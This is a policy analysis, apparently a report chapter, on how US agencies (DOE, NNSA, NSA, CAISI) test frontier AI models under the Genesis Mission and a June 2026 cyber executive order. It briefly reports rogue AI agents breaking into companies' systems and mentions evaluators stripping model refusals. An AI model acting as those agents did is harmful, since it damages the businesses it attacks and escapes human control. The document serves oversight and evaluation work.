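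The bill also risked duplicating Commerce's work. It gave DOE a program covering nearly all the dangers on which Commerce was to lead unclassified testing under an agreement the two departments reached six weeks later. It required DOE only to consult Commerce, along with four other agencies. Its instructions to avoid duplication applied to the new laboratory centers and DOE's own offices, but not to overlap between DOE and Commerce.

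The departments could still have divided the work sensibly. In their agreement, the Department of Energy planned to build on Commerce's work by adapting NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks to fields where the laboratories had special expertise, including scientific AI. But with a large authorization of its own, DOE would have needed Commerce's help less and might have built its own versions of the same tests.

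### How FASST ended

Congress never gave FASST a dedicated appropriation. In December 2024, the Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) still called it a "proposed initiative" and reopened the comment period because of "overwhelming public interest". The new deadline was February 17, 2025, four weeks after Biden left office. Both versions of the Department of Energy AI Act had lapsed by then, and the Trump administration did not continue the program under that name.

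The Genesis Mission took over FASST's plan to combine DOE's data, supercomputers and scientific models. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. NNSA's work with Anthropic also continued after FASST ended. The FASST bill's risk program never became law, and lawmakers later used separate bills to revisit who should evaluate AI.

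## The Genesis Mission and the laboratories' supercomputers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. It created the Genesis Mission, DOE's successor to FASST, to speed up science with AI. The order did not tell DOE to test AI companies' models for danger.

### The platform and its deadlines

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), directs the Secretary of Energy to build and run an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform is to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services with scientific datasets, AI models for particular sciences, AI agents that plan and analyze experiments, and robotic laboratories. For example, a materials scientist might train a model on decades of measurements, use an agent to propose new alloys, and have a robot make and test them.

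Three officials lead the Genesis Mission. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, provides "general leadership", and Energy Secretary Chris Wright carries out the mission at DOE. The order let Wright choose a senior appointee to run the mission day to day, and that job went to Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science.

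The order counts its deadlines in days from the signing:

| Deadline | Date | Task for the Secretary of Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add others securely |
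| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | Review which laboratories can run experiments under AI direction |
| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 1 year | November 24, 2026 | Send the President the first annual report |

Most of these tasks are inventories and plans. Only the demonstration needs a working product, and it has the weakest wording, since DOE must "seek to" achieve it if Congress has provided the money.

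The security rules are stricter. DOE must run the platform in line with federal requirements on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside partners who use its data, models or computers must follow uniform rules on access, privacy and export control, and DOE must hold users to the "highest standards of vetting and authorization". These rules protect the platform from espionage, theft and careless partners, but they do not require anyone to check whether a model on the platform could help an authorized user do harm.

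### What the order leaves out

The order does not require DOE to evaluate frontier models or study their safety. It does not mention red teaming, alignment or interpretability, or use the word "safety". It also does not mention the Commerce Department, so it leaves DOE's 2024 testing agreement with Commerce unchanged.

The "Evaluation and Reporting" section of the executive order concerns the mission's own progress. It requires the Secretary of Energy to report each year on the platform's condition, users, scientific results and partnerships with companies. DOE could comply fully without reporting on the risks of the models it uses.

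The order does leave DOE room to do such testing. The platform's computers must be able to run finished models, which testing requires, as well as train new ones. The order also preserves any authority DOE already has under other laws. The Secretary revises the list of challenges every year, in consultation with Kratsios and other agencies, so AI evaluation could be added without a new order.

So far the Genesis Mission's 26 challenges are mostly about using AI rather than evaluating it. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the Washington think tank IFP, groups their aims under headings such as cheaper energy, scientific breakthroughs and better manufacturing. One challenge, safeguarding nuclear materials from proliferation, is close to NNSA's reason for testing Claude, but it would use AI to detect nuclear threats, whereas NNSA's red teamers wanted to know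 whether the AI was itself a threat. IFP thinks 26 challenges are too many and says the Manhattan Project, to which the order compares the mission, had only one goal.

The mission could also create new AI systems to test. LawAI, a legal research institute, sees the order as a good opportunity to modernize oversight of dual-use research, meaning research that can serve harmful as well as useful ends. It is concerned about the combination of AI, large datasets and automated laboratories in fields such as biotechnology. An agent connected to a robotic laboratory might be able to carry out, without human help, a dangerous experiment that a chatbot could only suggest. DOE will be responsible for some of these systems, so it has good reason to evaluate them whatever happens to its role in testing commercial models.

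### Aires Tide and the 270-day demonstration

NNSA produced the mission's first public demonstration two months early. On June 24, 2026, it announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle that the three weapons laboratories and NNSA's manufacturing plant in Kansas City had developed using AI, supercomputers and 3D printing (NNSA, 2026). In May, scientists twice dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet over an Army test range in Utah, and NNSA considered both tests successful.

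NNSA says the Aires Tide test vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than one made by traditional methods. The agency gave no costs or dates to check those ratios against, and it did not separate AI's contribution from those of simulation and 3D printing. The weapons laboratories were running simulations on supercomputers long before the Genesis Mission. Aires Tide therefore shows that NNSA can design and build a test vehicle quickly, but it is weak evidence of how good the agency's AI is.

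Whether the demonstration also met the 270-day requirement depends on how the order is read. NNSA called it the "first tangible demonstration of the platform", and several of the 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and deterrence, so DOE could reasonably have counted it. But the order required a first operating version of an integrated national platform, and two supercomputers and a printed vehicle are only a small part of that.

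Gil had promised something broader. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) reported that he expected to present a minimum viable product, an early version with only the basic features, during 2026. In September, the department's web page *The Genesis Mission* (2025) still said that the mission "is building" the platform. DOE had unveiled it by November, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). DOE most likely did enough to meet the order's soft wording but still has much of the platform to build.

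### The projects

DOE began in December 2025 by announcing $320 million for AI projects in science, most of it for its own national laboratories, as Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. It then invited universities, companies and laboratories to propose projects, and received more proposals than for any earlier funding offer.

In July 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) chose 278 projects for the Genesis Mission. DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) reports that universities lead 168 of them, DOE's laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest project will receive $60 million over three years to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run. In October DOE added 12 larger "Phase II" projects, worth $159 million altogether, and six smaller ones. That would bring the total to 296, although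 DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) gives it as 297.

How many of the 297 concern the reliability, evaluation or inner workings of AI? DOE sorted the July projects by the kind of institution in charge, not by subject, so its announcements do not give a count. But the larger awards give some indication of its priorities. Nine of the 12 Phase II projects deal with:

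- a digital model of a fusion machine
- the structure of RNA
- particle physics calculations
- geothermal reservoirs
- the extraction of rare-earth elements
- the design of enzymes
- microchips for extreme conditions
- the operation of particle accelerators
- error correction for quantum computers

None of these nine is mainly about AI reliability, evaluation or interpretability, and neither is the $60 million nuclear project. That makes zero out of ten, with the other 287 projects uncategorized. The ten are not a random sample, because they are among the most expensive. Research on AI reliability can be cheap, so some of the small projects may well concern it. Many of the others will also have to check their models' predictions against experiments. This is a form of evaluation, but each check covers one scientific problem, such as how often a model is wrong about enzymes, and does not show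 whether a general chatbot can help a terrorist.

### The partners and the money

AI companies supply much of what the researchers use. In July, DOE promised the chosen teams access to advanced models and software from industry partners, and time on the laboratories' computers. At least 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, had signed memorandums with DOE by the time of IFP's analysis. The Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies, universities and others contribute, grew from about 40 members in July to about 70 in November.

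AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reports that consortium members had committed more than $800 million by the July summit. Google's share included $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for using a model. Wilkinson reported that industry's commitments had reached $2.5 billion by November. Much of this is computing time and access to models rather than cash. If a company values its tokens at their retail price, its pledge can exceed what it spends to provide them.

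The government's own figures mix money that DOE has awarded with pledges and requests:

| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First awards, December 2025 | $320 million | Announced by DOE, mostly for its laboratories |
| Research awards announced in July 2026 | Over $250 million | From DOE's budget |
| Phase II projects, October 2026 | $159 million | Announced by DOE |
| Defense Department, fiscal years 2026 and 2027 | Over $1.5 billion | "On track", according to the department |
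| Request for DOE's AI and quantum office, fiscal year 2027 | $1.2 billion | Both chambers of Congress rejected it |
| Senate draft for Genesis work at DOE, fiscal year 2027 | Up to about $468 million | Congress has not passed it |

The Defense Department's share is a large part of the more than $5 billion that federal agencies have committed. DOE can't simply spend that money on its own laboratories, since each agency has its own purposes. Funding for selected projects isn't guaranteed either, because DOE can still cancel negotiations with any team it chose in July.

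Gil told Wilkinson that funding limits the mission's impact and that the mission can't reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. A temporary spending law keeps DOE and its laboratories at last year's funding levels until December 11. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reported in June that Gil also wants a bipartisan law to give the mission a permanent legal basis. A new president can revoke an executive order, as happened with Executive Order 14110.

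### The dispute over research money

Four days before the order creating the Genesis Mission, DOE announced a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. Cho reported that scientists feared the department would create it by taking parts of the Office of Science, which spends $8.2 billion a year on research from biofuels to particle physics. A year later, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes Gil rejecting reports that he was diverting research funds to Genesis.

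The budget partly supports the critics. IFP found that most of the money in the first rounds came from DOE's regular appropriations or from funds the laboratories set aside for their own research. Only part was new, from a 2025 law that gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI in science and $115 million for NNSA. Unless Congress adds money, funding Genesis projects from the regular budget leaves less for other projects.

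But IFP also found that the 26 challenges draw largely on research the laboratories were already doing, which supports Gil's side. If DOE funds the same fusion project as before and now calls it part of Genesis, no program has lost money. Settling the dispute would require comparing what each program received before and after Genesis began, and finding out which Genesis projects would have received money anyway. The public totals don't show either.

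The administration's plans for 2027 make the worry easier to understand, because they would fund AI while cutting other science. According to AIP, the administration asked Congress to cut one group of environmental modeling programs by 76 percent and focus what remained on AI and the Genesis Mission. DOE's computing research would lose only 1 percent. In July Kratsios acknowledged that federal research funding as a whole would fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. These are requests, and Congress has already turned down the largest one for AI.

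The dispute matters for AI testing mainly because laboratories pursue the work that is funded. A physicist who knows both nuclear weapons and machine learning can now join a well-funded project that uses AI for design, but the order provides no comparable funding for testing what a company's model can do.

### The size of the machines

DOE often points to its supercomputers as a reason to give it a large role in AI. Its three largest machines ranked second, third and fourth in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking, behind China's LineShine, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, runs at 1.809 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second). Frontier, at Oak Ridge, reaches 1.353 exaflops, and Aurora, at Argonne, reaches slightly more than one.

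But this ranking is a poor measure of performance on AI work. It tests how fast a machine solves a huge set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which keep about 16 decimal digits. Training a language model doesn't require that much precision, though simulating a nuclear explosion may. Developers usually do most of the training with 16-bit or shorter numbers, which the same processors handle much faster. HPE (2025), Frontier's manufacturer, reports that the machine reached 11.4 exaflops on a benchmark that allows lower precision, more than eight times its standard score.

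The ranking also omits most competing machines, since AI companies rarely enter theirs. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new in November, the fewest in the list's history. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) attributes this to AI data centers absorbing the new hardware. El Capitan's second place therefore shows how it compares with other scientific machines, but provides very little evidence of how it compares with AI companies' machines.

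### A training run on El Capitan

A better comparison is to ask how long El Capitan would need to train a large model. Suppose the training takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level above which Executive Order 14110 had required companies to report. El Capitan has roughly 44,500 processors, each with a peak speed of about 980 trillion 16-bit operations a second. No training run keeps processors at their peak, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. If the run achieves 35 percent of the peak, the machine's useful speed is:

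44,500 × 980 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.35 ≈ 1.53 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second

Dividing 10<sup>26</sup> by that speed gives about 6.55 million seconds, or 76 days.

TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists El Capitan with 11,340,000 cores. The ranking counts 252 cores for each of the machine's AMD MI300A processors (24 ordinary cores and 228 graphics units), which gives 45,000 processors. That many processors would shorten the run by only a day. The peak speed is AMD's own rating.

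The 35 percent utilization is much less certain. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained Llama 3.1 on Nvidia processors, but El Capitan's designers built it for weapons simulations, and its staff would have to adapt the training software to AMD's hardware. The run would take 106 days at 25 percent and 53 days at 50 percent.

The same method gives very different results for other machines:

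| Machine | Processors | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 35 percent of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Venado, Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hoppers | About 3.6 years |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | About 38,000 AMD MI250Xs | About 7.5 months |
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | About 44,500 AMD MI300As | 76 days |
| A company cluster of 200,000 Nvidia H100s | 200,000 | 17 days |
| Solstice, planned for Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwells | About 15 days |
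| One million H100s | 1,000,000 | 3 days |

The 200,000-processor cluster is about as large as the one Elon Musk's company xAI already had in Memphis in 2025. Solstice is one of two AI machines that Argonne planned with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. The other, Equinox, has a tenth as many processors. Solstice will have about five times El Capitan's power for this kind of work, which would be a large improvement for DOE but not enough to overtake the companies.

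Companies also have far more machines. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has AI processors equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, as 翁 reported in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (2026). It also estimates that five American cloud companies controlled about 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Each of El Capitan's processors is almost exactly as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so the whole machine has about 0.3 percent of the world's supply. If the five companies still control 71 percent, they have on average the equivalent of nearly 50 El Capitans each.

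Training a model at this scale on El Capitan would therefore be possible but unattractive. NNSA would have to give up its most powerful machine for two and a half months, and developers also need many smaller runs before the main one. A model that took ten times as much computing would occupy the machine for two years. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* reports that Gil has been outspoken about the gap in the government's AI supercomputing. IFP sensibly concludes that, because industry can spend so much more, DOE should consider whether it would do better to coordinate others' work and reduce their risks than to compete with them.

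### Company models on classified machines

Venado may be the most important of these machines for testing a frontier model, though it would be nearly useless for training one. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on it for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos planned to move the machine to a classified network. OpenAI also promised that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety.

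To put a model on a classified network, the company gives the weights to the laboratory, which installs them on an approved machine. Cleared staff query the model there, and their questions and its answers never leave the network. The company can't monitor how the model is used or update it remotely, so the laboratory's copy falls behind the public version unless someone installs a newer one.

This arrangement solves the hardest practical problem in testing models on nuclear topics, how to ask a commercial model a question that contains Restricted Data. It also shows that at least one leading developer will let its model weights leave its own data centers under the right conditions. OpenAI did this voluntarily, presumably both as a public service and because it valued having the weapons laboratories as customers.

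OpenAI provided its model to help with research, so a laboratory might need a separate agreement to strip out the safeguards, retrain the model on weapons data or report its weaknesses to other agencies. The installed version may also differ from the public one. Weapons designers at Los Alamos have legitimate reasons to ask about implosion, and the developer might relax some restrictions so that the model can answer such questions. Tests on such a version could show what weapons information the model can produce, but not how well the public version's safeguards block it.

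It is also unclear how much the laboratories rely on these models for weapons work. Aires Tide's designers used Venado and El Capitan, but NNSA did not identify the AI systems involved, which could have been OpenAI's, the laboratories' own or both.

### What a test needs

A rough calculation shows how much less computing a test needs than a training run. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Consider a large test of an imaginary model that uses 400 billion parameters at a time. The testers ask 10,000 questions, repeat each one 100 times to catch rare answers, and allow 10,000 tokens for each attempt. That makes 10<sup>10</sup> tokens and:

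2 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>10</sup> = 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations

This is 12,500 times less than the training run in the earlier estimate. Running a model usually uses the processors less efficiently than training does, but even at 10 percent of peak speed, Venado could finish the whole test in about nine hours and El Capitan in about half an hour.

Many useful tests are smaller than that. Having human experts question a model one message at a time takes very little computing, however difficult their questions. Fine-tuning the model before a test also takes little computing. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training the same model on a billion tokens of technical reports would take 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. A thousand of El Capitan's processors could do that in about two hours at 35 percent of their peak speed.

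Memory sets the minimum size of the machine. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up about two terabytes. El Capitan's processors have 128 gigabytes of memory each, so the weights alone would fill 16 of them, and running the model takes more memory. A few dozen processors would be enough for a small team. CAISI could afford to buy or rent a system of that size for any test that doesn't involve classified questions.

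Money can't easily buy access to the model. With the weights, testers can ask classified questions on their own network, remove the refusals and look inside the model. But a company's filters, such as Anthropic's nuclear classifier, often run as separate programs around the model. To check whether these filters work, testers need the live system as the public will use it, and they can send it only unclassified questions. A thorough nuclear test would therefore need both the weights and the live system.

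DOE has an advantage over Commerce in secure hosting because its weapons laboratories have run classified computers for decades. The laboratories would still have to satisfy the developer about who can copy the model's weights and what happens to the weights after the test.

The remaining difficulty is getting time on the laboratories' supercomputers, which already have other users. El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons. Scientists compete for time on Frontier and Aurora, usually months in advance, though laboratory directors can set some aside for urgent work. A developer may give testers only a few weeks with a model before its release. DOE could avoid the wait by reserving a small classified system for testing, with a few dozen processors that stay free until a new model arrives. This would cost very little compared with the Genesis Mission's budget, and would be more useful for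 testing than a share of a much larger supercomputer.

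## The June 2026 executive order and the National Security Agency's classified benchmarks

DOE has classified computers that could run secret tests of AI models, but President Trump put other agencies in charge when he set up a formal process for such tests in 2026. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, is mainly about cybersecurity, and much of it directs agencies to protect government networks and help hospitals, banks and utilities protect theirs. Section 3 calls for classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the final decision on which models count as dangerous enough for early government access.

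### How section 3 works

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" and a voluntary framework for developers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. In a cyber benchmark, a model might have to find a flaw in a program, write code to exploit it, or move through a simulated company network. Testers score the model, and if it reaches a threshold, it is a "covered frontier model". The order does not list the tasks or specify the threshold.

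A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

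The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer than that. But 30 days is a maximum, and a company could offer much less. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, broadly welcomed the order. Theo Bearman, one of the experts Rosen and O'Brien quote in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, wants evaluators to be able to use the whole period. Bearman notes that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies gave them.

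The 30 days apply to covered models, but NSA can hardly know whether a model is covered before testing it. So developers presumably have to provide some access earlier, on terms that the order left to the framework.

The order also told the Treasury, in consultation with NSA and others, to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the release of patches. The early access makes more sense given this plan. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws, a few weeks' head start would let defenders fix some of them before attackers can use the model.

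Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or government approval before release. A company can refuse to take part, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or the reviews are too short. Joe O'Brien of IAPS adds that companies use their most capable models internally first and never release some of them. A model that stays inside the company might never have an access period, because that period depends on a planned release.

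Companies may still feel pressure to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. It suggests Congress consider how such actions affect compliance with the order. A developer that expects the government to intervene anyway has good reason to let NSA see a model first.

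### Who decides

The order divides the work unevenly among the agencies:

| Agency or official | Designing the benchmark and framework | Deciding what counts as a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Shares the lead | Its director decides |
| CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency | Shares the lead | Consulted |
| Treasury | Shares the lead | No stated role |
| National Cyber Director, at the White House | Consulted | Consulted |
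| The President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| NIST, for the Commerce Department | Consulted | No stated role |
| DOE | Not named | Not named |

Commerce therefore has a say in the design, through CAISI's parent agency, but no stated role in the decision. DOE's position is weaker because it has no right to take part. It can join only under an instruction for the lead agencies to coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate".

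The wording leaves some doubt about what NSA's director decides. The order directs the three lead agencies to determine the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the director. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. Rosen and O'Brien take it to mean that the director decides which models have reached it. NSA probably does both in practice, since the order names nobody else to apply the threshold.

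President Biden had already directed NSA to prepare classified cyber tests in a 2024 memorandum. President Trump's order added a formal category of models, with NSA's director deciding which models belong in it, and a period of government access to them. There is no equivalent category for nuclear risk, so a model that was excellent at weapons physics but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, even if it worried NNSA.

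Bearman wants the definition of a covered model to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, as well as the ability to do AI research autonomously. Otherwise, Bearman warns, the government may not see other dangers until they materialize. The gap may be small for general-purpose models. These often improve at science and programming together, so many of the models that concern NNSA may pass the cyber threshold anyway. The gap is more serious for specialized scientific models, the kind DOE is helping to build through the Genesis Mission.

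IAPS does see a role for DOE, but mostly in a different kind of testing. Christopher Covino, another of its researchers, thinks the national laboratories could lead in developing AI systems for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines and pumps. The laboratories have the testbeds, the expertise and the relationships with infrastructure owners. They would test whether a utility can rely on an AI system to defend it, whereas NSA's benchmark is meant to measure how much damage a new model could do. The laboratories' testing would be close to Oak Ridge's existing work on AI security.

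### The arguments over secrecy and speed

The administration argues for speed in the order's opening section. It credits American leadership in AI to talent, innovation and a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation", and promises that the best and most secure technology will be "deployed rapidly" against threats. On this view, a long mandatory review would deprive defenders of the tools they need and help foreign competitors catch up. The 30-day limit and the ban on licensing follow from this reasoning.

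The order gives no reason for keeping the benchmark secret, but several are plausible. If the tasks became public, developers could train models on them and the scores would mean little. Some tasks might use flaws that nobody has fixed, or reveal how NSA breaks into foreign networks. A company that knew the exact threshold could also try to keep a model's score just below it.

These are good reasons for hiding the tasks and perhaps the exact threshold, but weaker ones for hiding everything else, such as the general kinds of ability the benchmark measures or how many models have passed the threshold. The government also has more choice here than with nuclear tests, because the Atomic Energy Act automatically makes weapons data secret and no law does the same for cyber benchmarks. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide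 how much a company learns about its own model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects more to the concentration of power than to the secrecy. In its reading, the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. For example, if the benchmark underestimates models that work in teams, the NSA might keep passing dangerous ones without anyone outside the agency noticing. If the benchmark overestimates models, it would delay harmless ones, and their developers could not examine the test to challenge it.

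Its author, Mingyan Liu, would add an independent assessor with security clearances. The Defense Department would choose the assessor from federally funded research and development centers, which work for the government under long-term contracts. Liu suggests four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. They already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and resources but thinks this is manageable because the centers already work for the Defense Department.

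This would help catch technical errors, but all four centers have close ties to the Defense Department, which includes NSA. An assessor that relies on the department for most of its work may hesitate to tell one of the department's agencies that a benchmark is poor. DOE's laboratories could be more independent of NSA. Nearly all are federally funded research and development centers too, and several have cleared staff and classified computers. But they use models from OpenAI and Anthropic and work with both companies on the Genesis Mission, so they are less independent of developers than Liu would like.

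A similar objection applies to DOE's own testing. NNSA supplied the warning signs for Anthropic's nuclear classifier and checked the classifier's results, and it has published no outside review of either step. Liu's proposal would be harder to carry out at DOE, because few people outside the department and its contractors have the clearances and weapons experience to check NNSA's work.

### The framework after August

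The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, according to a White House official quoted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Talks on the next steps were under way. The subject had become more urgent a few weeks earlier, when rogue AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

The framework was finished, but its criteria were not made public. On October 9, more than two months after the deadline, the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that there was still no public definition of a covered model or standard for choosing trusted partners. Withholding the standard is harder to justify on security grounds than withholding the definition, because knowing how to qualify would not help a hospital or a power company attack anyone. Early access to a frontier model could also be commercially valuable. Liu wants NIST to publish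 the criteria, in consultation with NSA and CISA.

In late August, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), which went beyond the order's definition. NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary program. Asking for every model is not unreasonable, since NSA cannot find the dangerous ones by testing only those that developers already suspect. But it would make the agency a routine tester of commercial AI, which is closer to the job that Commerce gave CAISI.

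Some developers may hesitate because NSA attacks foreign computer networks as well as defending American ones, and a model that is very good at finding flaws would help with both. The order provides for limits on the government's use of covered models and protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, but leaves the details to the framework. Anthropic has a further reason for caution because the Defense Department, NSA's parent, declared the company a supply-chain risk in February. The Congressional Research Service also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would be an attractive target for attackers.

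### CAISI moves closer to the White House

While NSA's role was growing, CAISI was losing people and had stopped publishing. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months, ABC News reported. The head of NIST has been acting director since. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The center still had not resumed releasing them in November, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

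The halt matters more because NNSA does not publish its findings on Claude and NSA's benchmark is classified, so CAISI had been the main source of public government evidence about what frontier models could do. Publishing had also let outside researchers criticize CAISI's methods, which they cannot do with NNSA's or NSA's. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

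On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center about six months earlier, according to a Commerce official. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. By early November, officials at the center had been told to report informally to a White House office, though it is unclear whether all three had moved.

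Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hopes such institutions will have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think being closer to the President could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since a better-funded center might also find it harder to publish an unwelcome result. The earlier halt in publication makes the critics' concern more plausible, but nobody has shown that officials changed a finding.

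The move could give CAISI more influence over NSA's decisions. Under the June order, NSA's director must consult Kratsios and Cairncross about covered models but need not consult NIST. If CAISI's senior staff now work for those two men, its test results have a more direct route to NSA than they had through Commerce. Kratsios also provides general leadership for the Genesis Mission, so one White House official is now involved in both CAISI's work and DOE's largest AI program. That might make joint tests easier to arrange, although neither department has announced any as a result.

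### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on social media. Its job is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and its contacts with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. The announcement followed a White House lunch where, Trump said, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. The administration has not explained how it will monitor whether the companies comply.

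Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members it names are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. ANI's *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes the four as its leadership team, which answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

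None of these six officials comes from DOE or Commerce. DOE may still be represented, because the administration does not appear to have published a complete list of members, but DOE has no place in the leadership team. NSA is much better connected. It belongs to both the Defense Department and the group of intelligence agencies that Clayton coordinates, and it shares the lead under section 3 with Bessent's department.

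The Force's announced duties do not include testing models or choosing who tests them, so DOE's apparent absence from it does not remove any of DOE's existing work. The absence could matter if the agencies disagree. For example, NNSA might want two more weeks with a model that its developer is eager to release, when NSA has already finished its cyber tests. The officials best placed to settle the dispute would include NSA's superiors but might not include anyone from DOE.

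### A second classified tester

At least two agencies, DOE and NSA, can now claim a role in testing frontier models in secret, and NSA's role has clearer presidential backing. NSA's director can place a model in a category that makes early government access possible. DOE lost its presidential assignment to lead the testing of AI models for nuclear risks three days after Trump signed the cyber order, and no public document since then gives the Secretary of Energy a comparable power to designate a model as a nuclear risk and request access to it.

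NSA cannot compel a company to provide a model, and a later president could revoke the order. The order also expressly preserves any authority that the law gives to a department, including DOE's control over nuclear secrets. NSA would therefore still need DOE's cooperation to test models on nuclear weapons design, which leaves the two agencies little reason to compete in that field.

The order refers to access for "the Federal Government", not NSA alone, so a developer could let NNSA examine a covered model during the same 30-day access period as NSA. NNSA would need its questions ready in advance and a system approved for Restricted Data. If the lead agencies made shared access a regular practice, DOE would see many of the most capable models without negotiating separately for each one. But the order does not require them to invite DOE, and a developer's terms for cyber testing might not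 allow other uses.

The overlap is greater in cybersecurity. DOE claims to lead adversarial testing for cyber threats to the power grid, but NSA now decides which models have cyber capabilities dangerous enough to need early attention. The laboratories could still contribute realistic tests involving power plants and pipelines, where knowledge of the equipment matters as much as skill with code. A developer that has already worked with NSA and CAISI would gain little from repeating most other hacking tests at a DOE laboratory.

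NSA's involvement also makes DOE's classified computers less distinctive. Before June, they were an obvious place for CAISI to send a test that could not run on an open network. CAISI can now try to arrange a classified cyber test with NSA, which has a formal role in the government's program. DOE's strongest remaining advantage is the knowledge of its weapons scientists, which the June order does not replace or make any provision to use.

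## Bills that would place AI evaluation in the Energy Department or in Commerce

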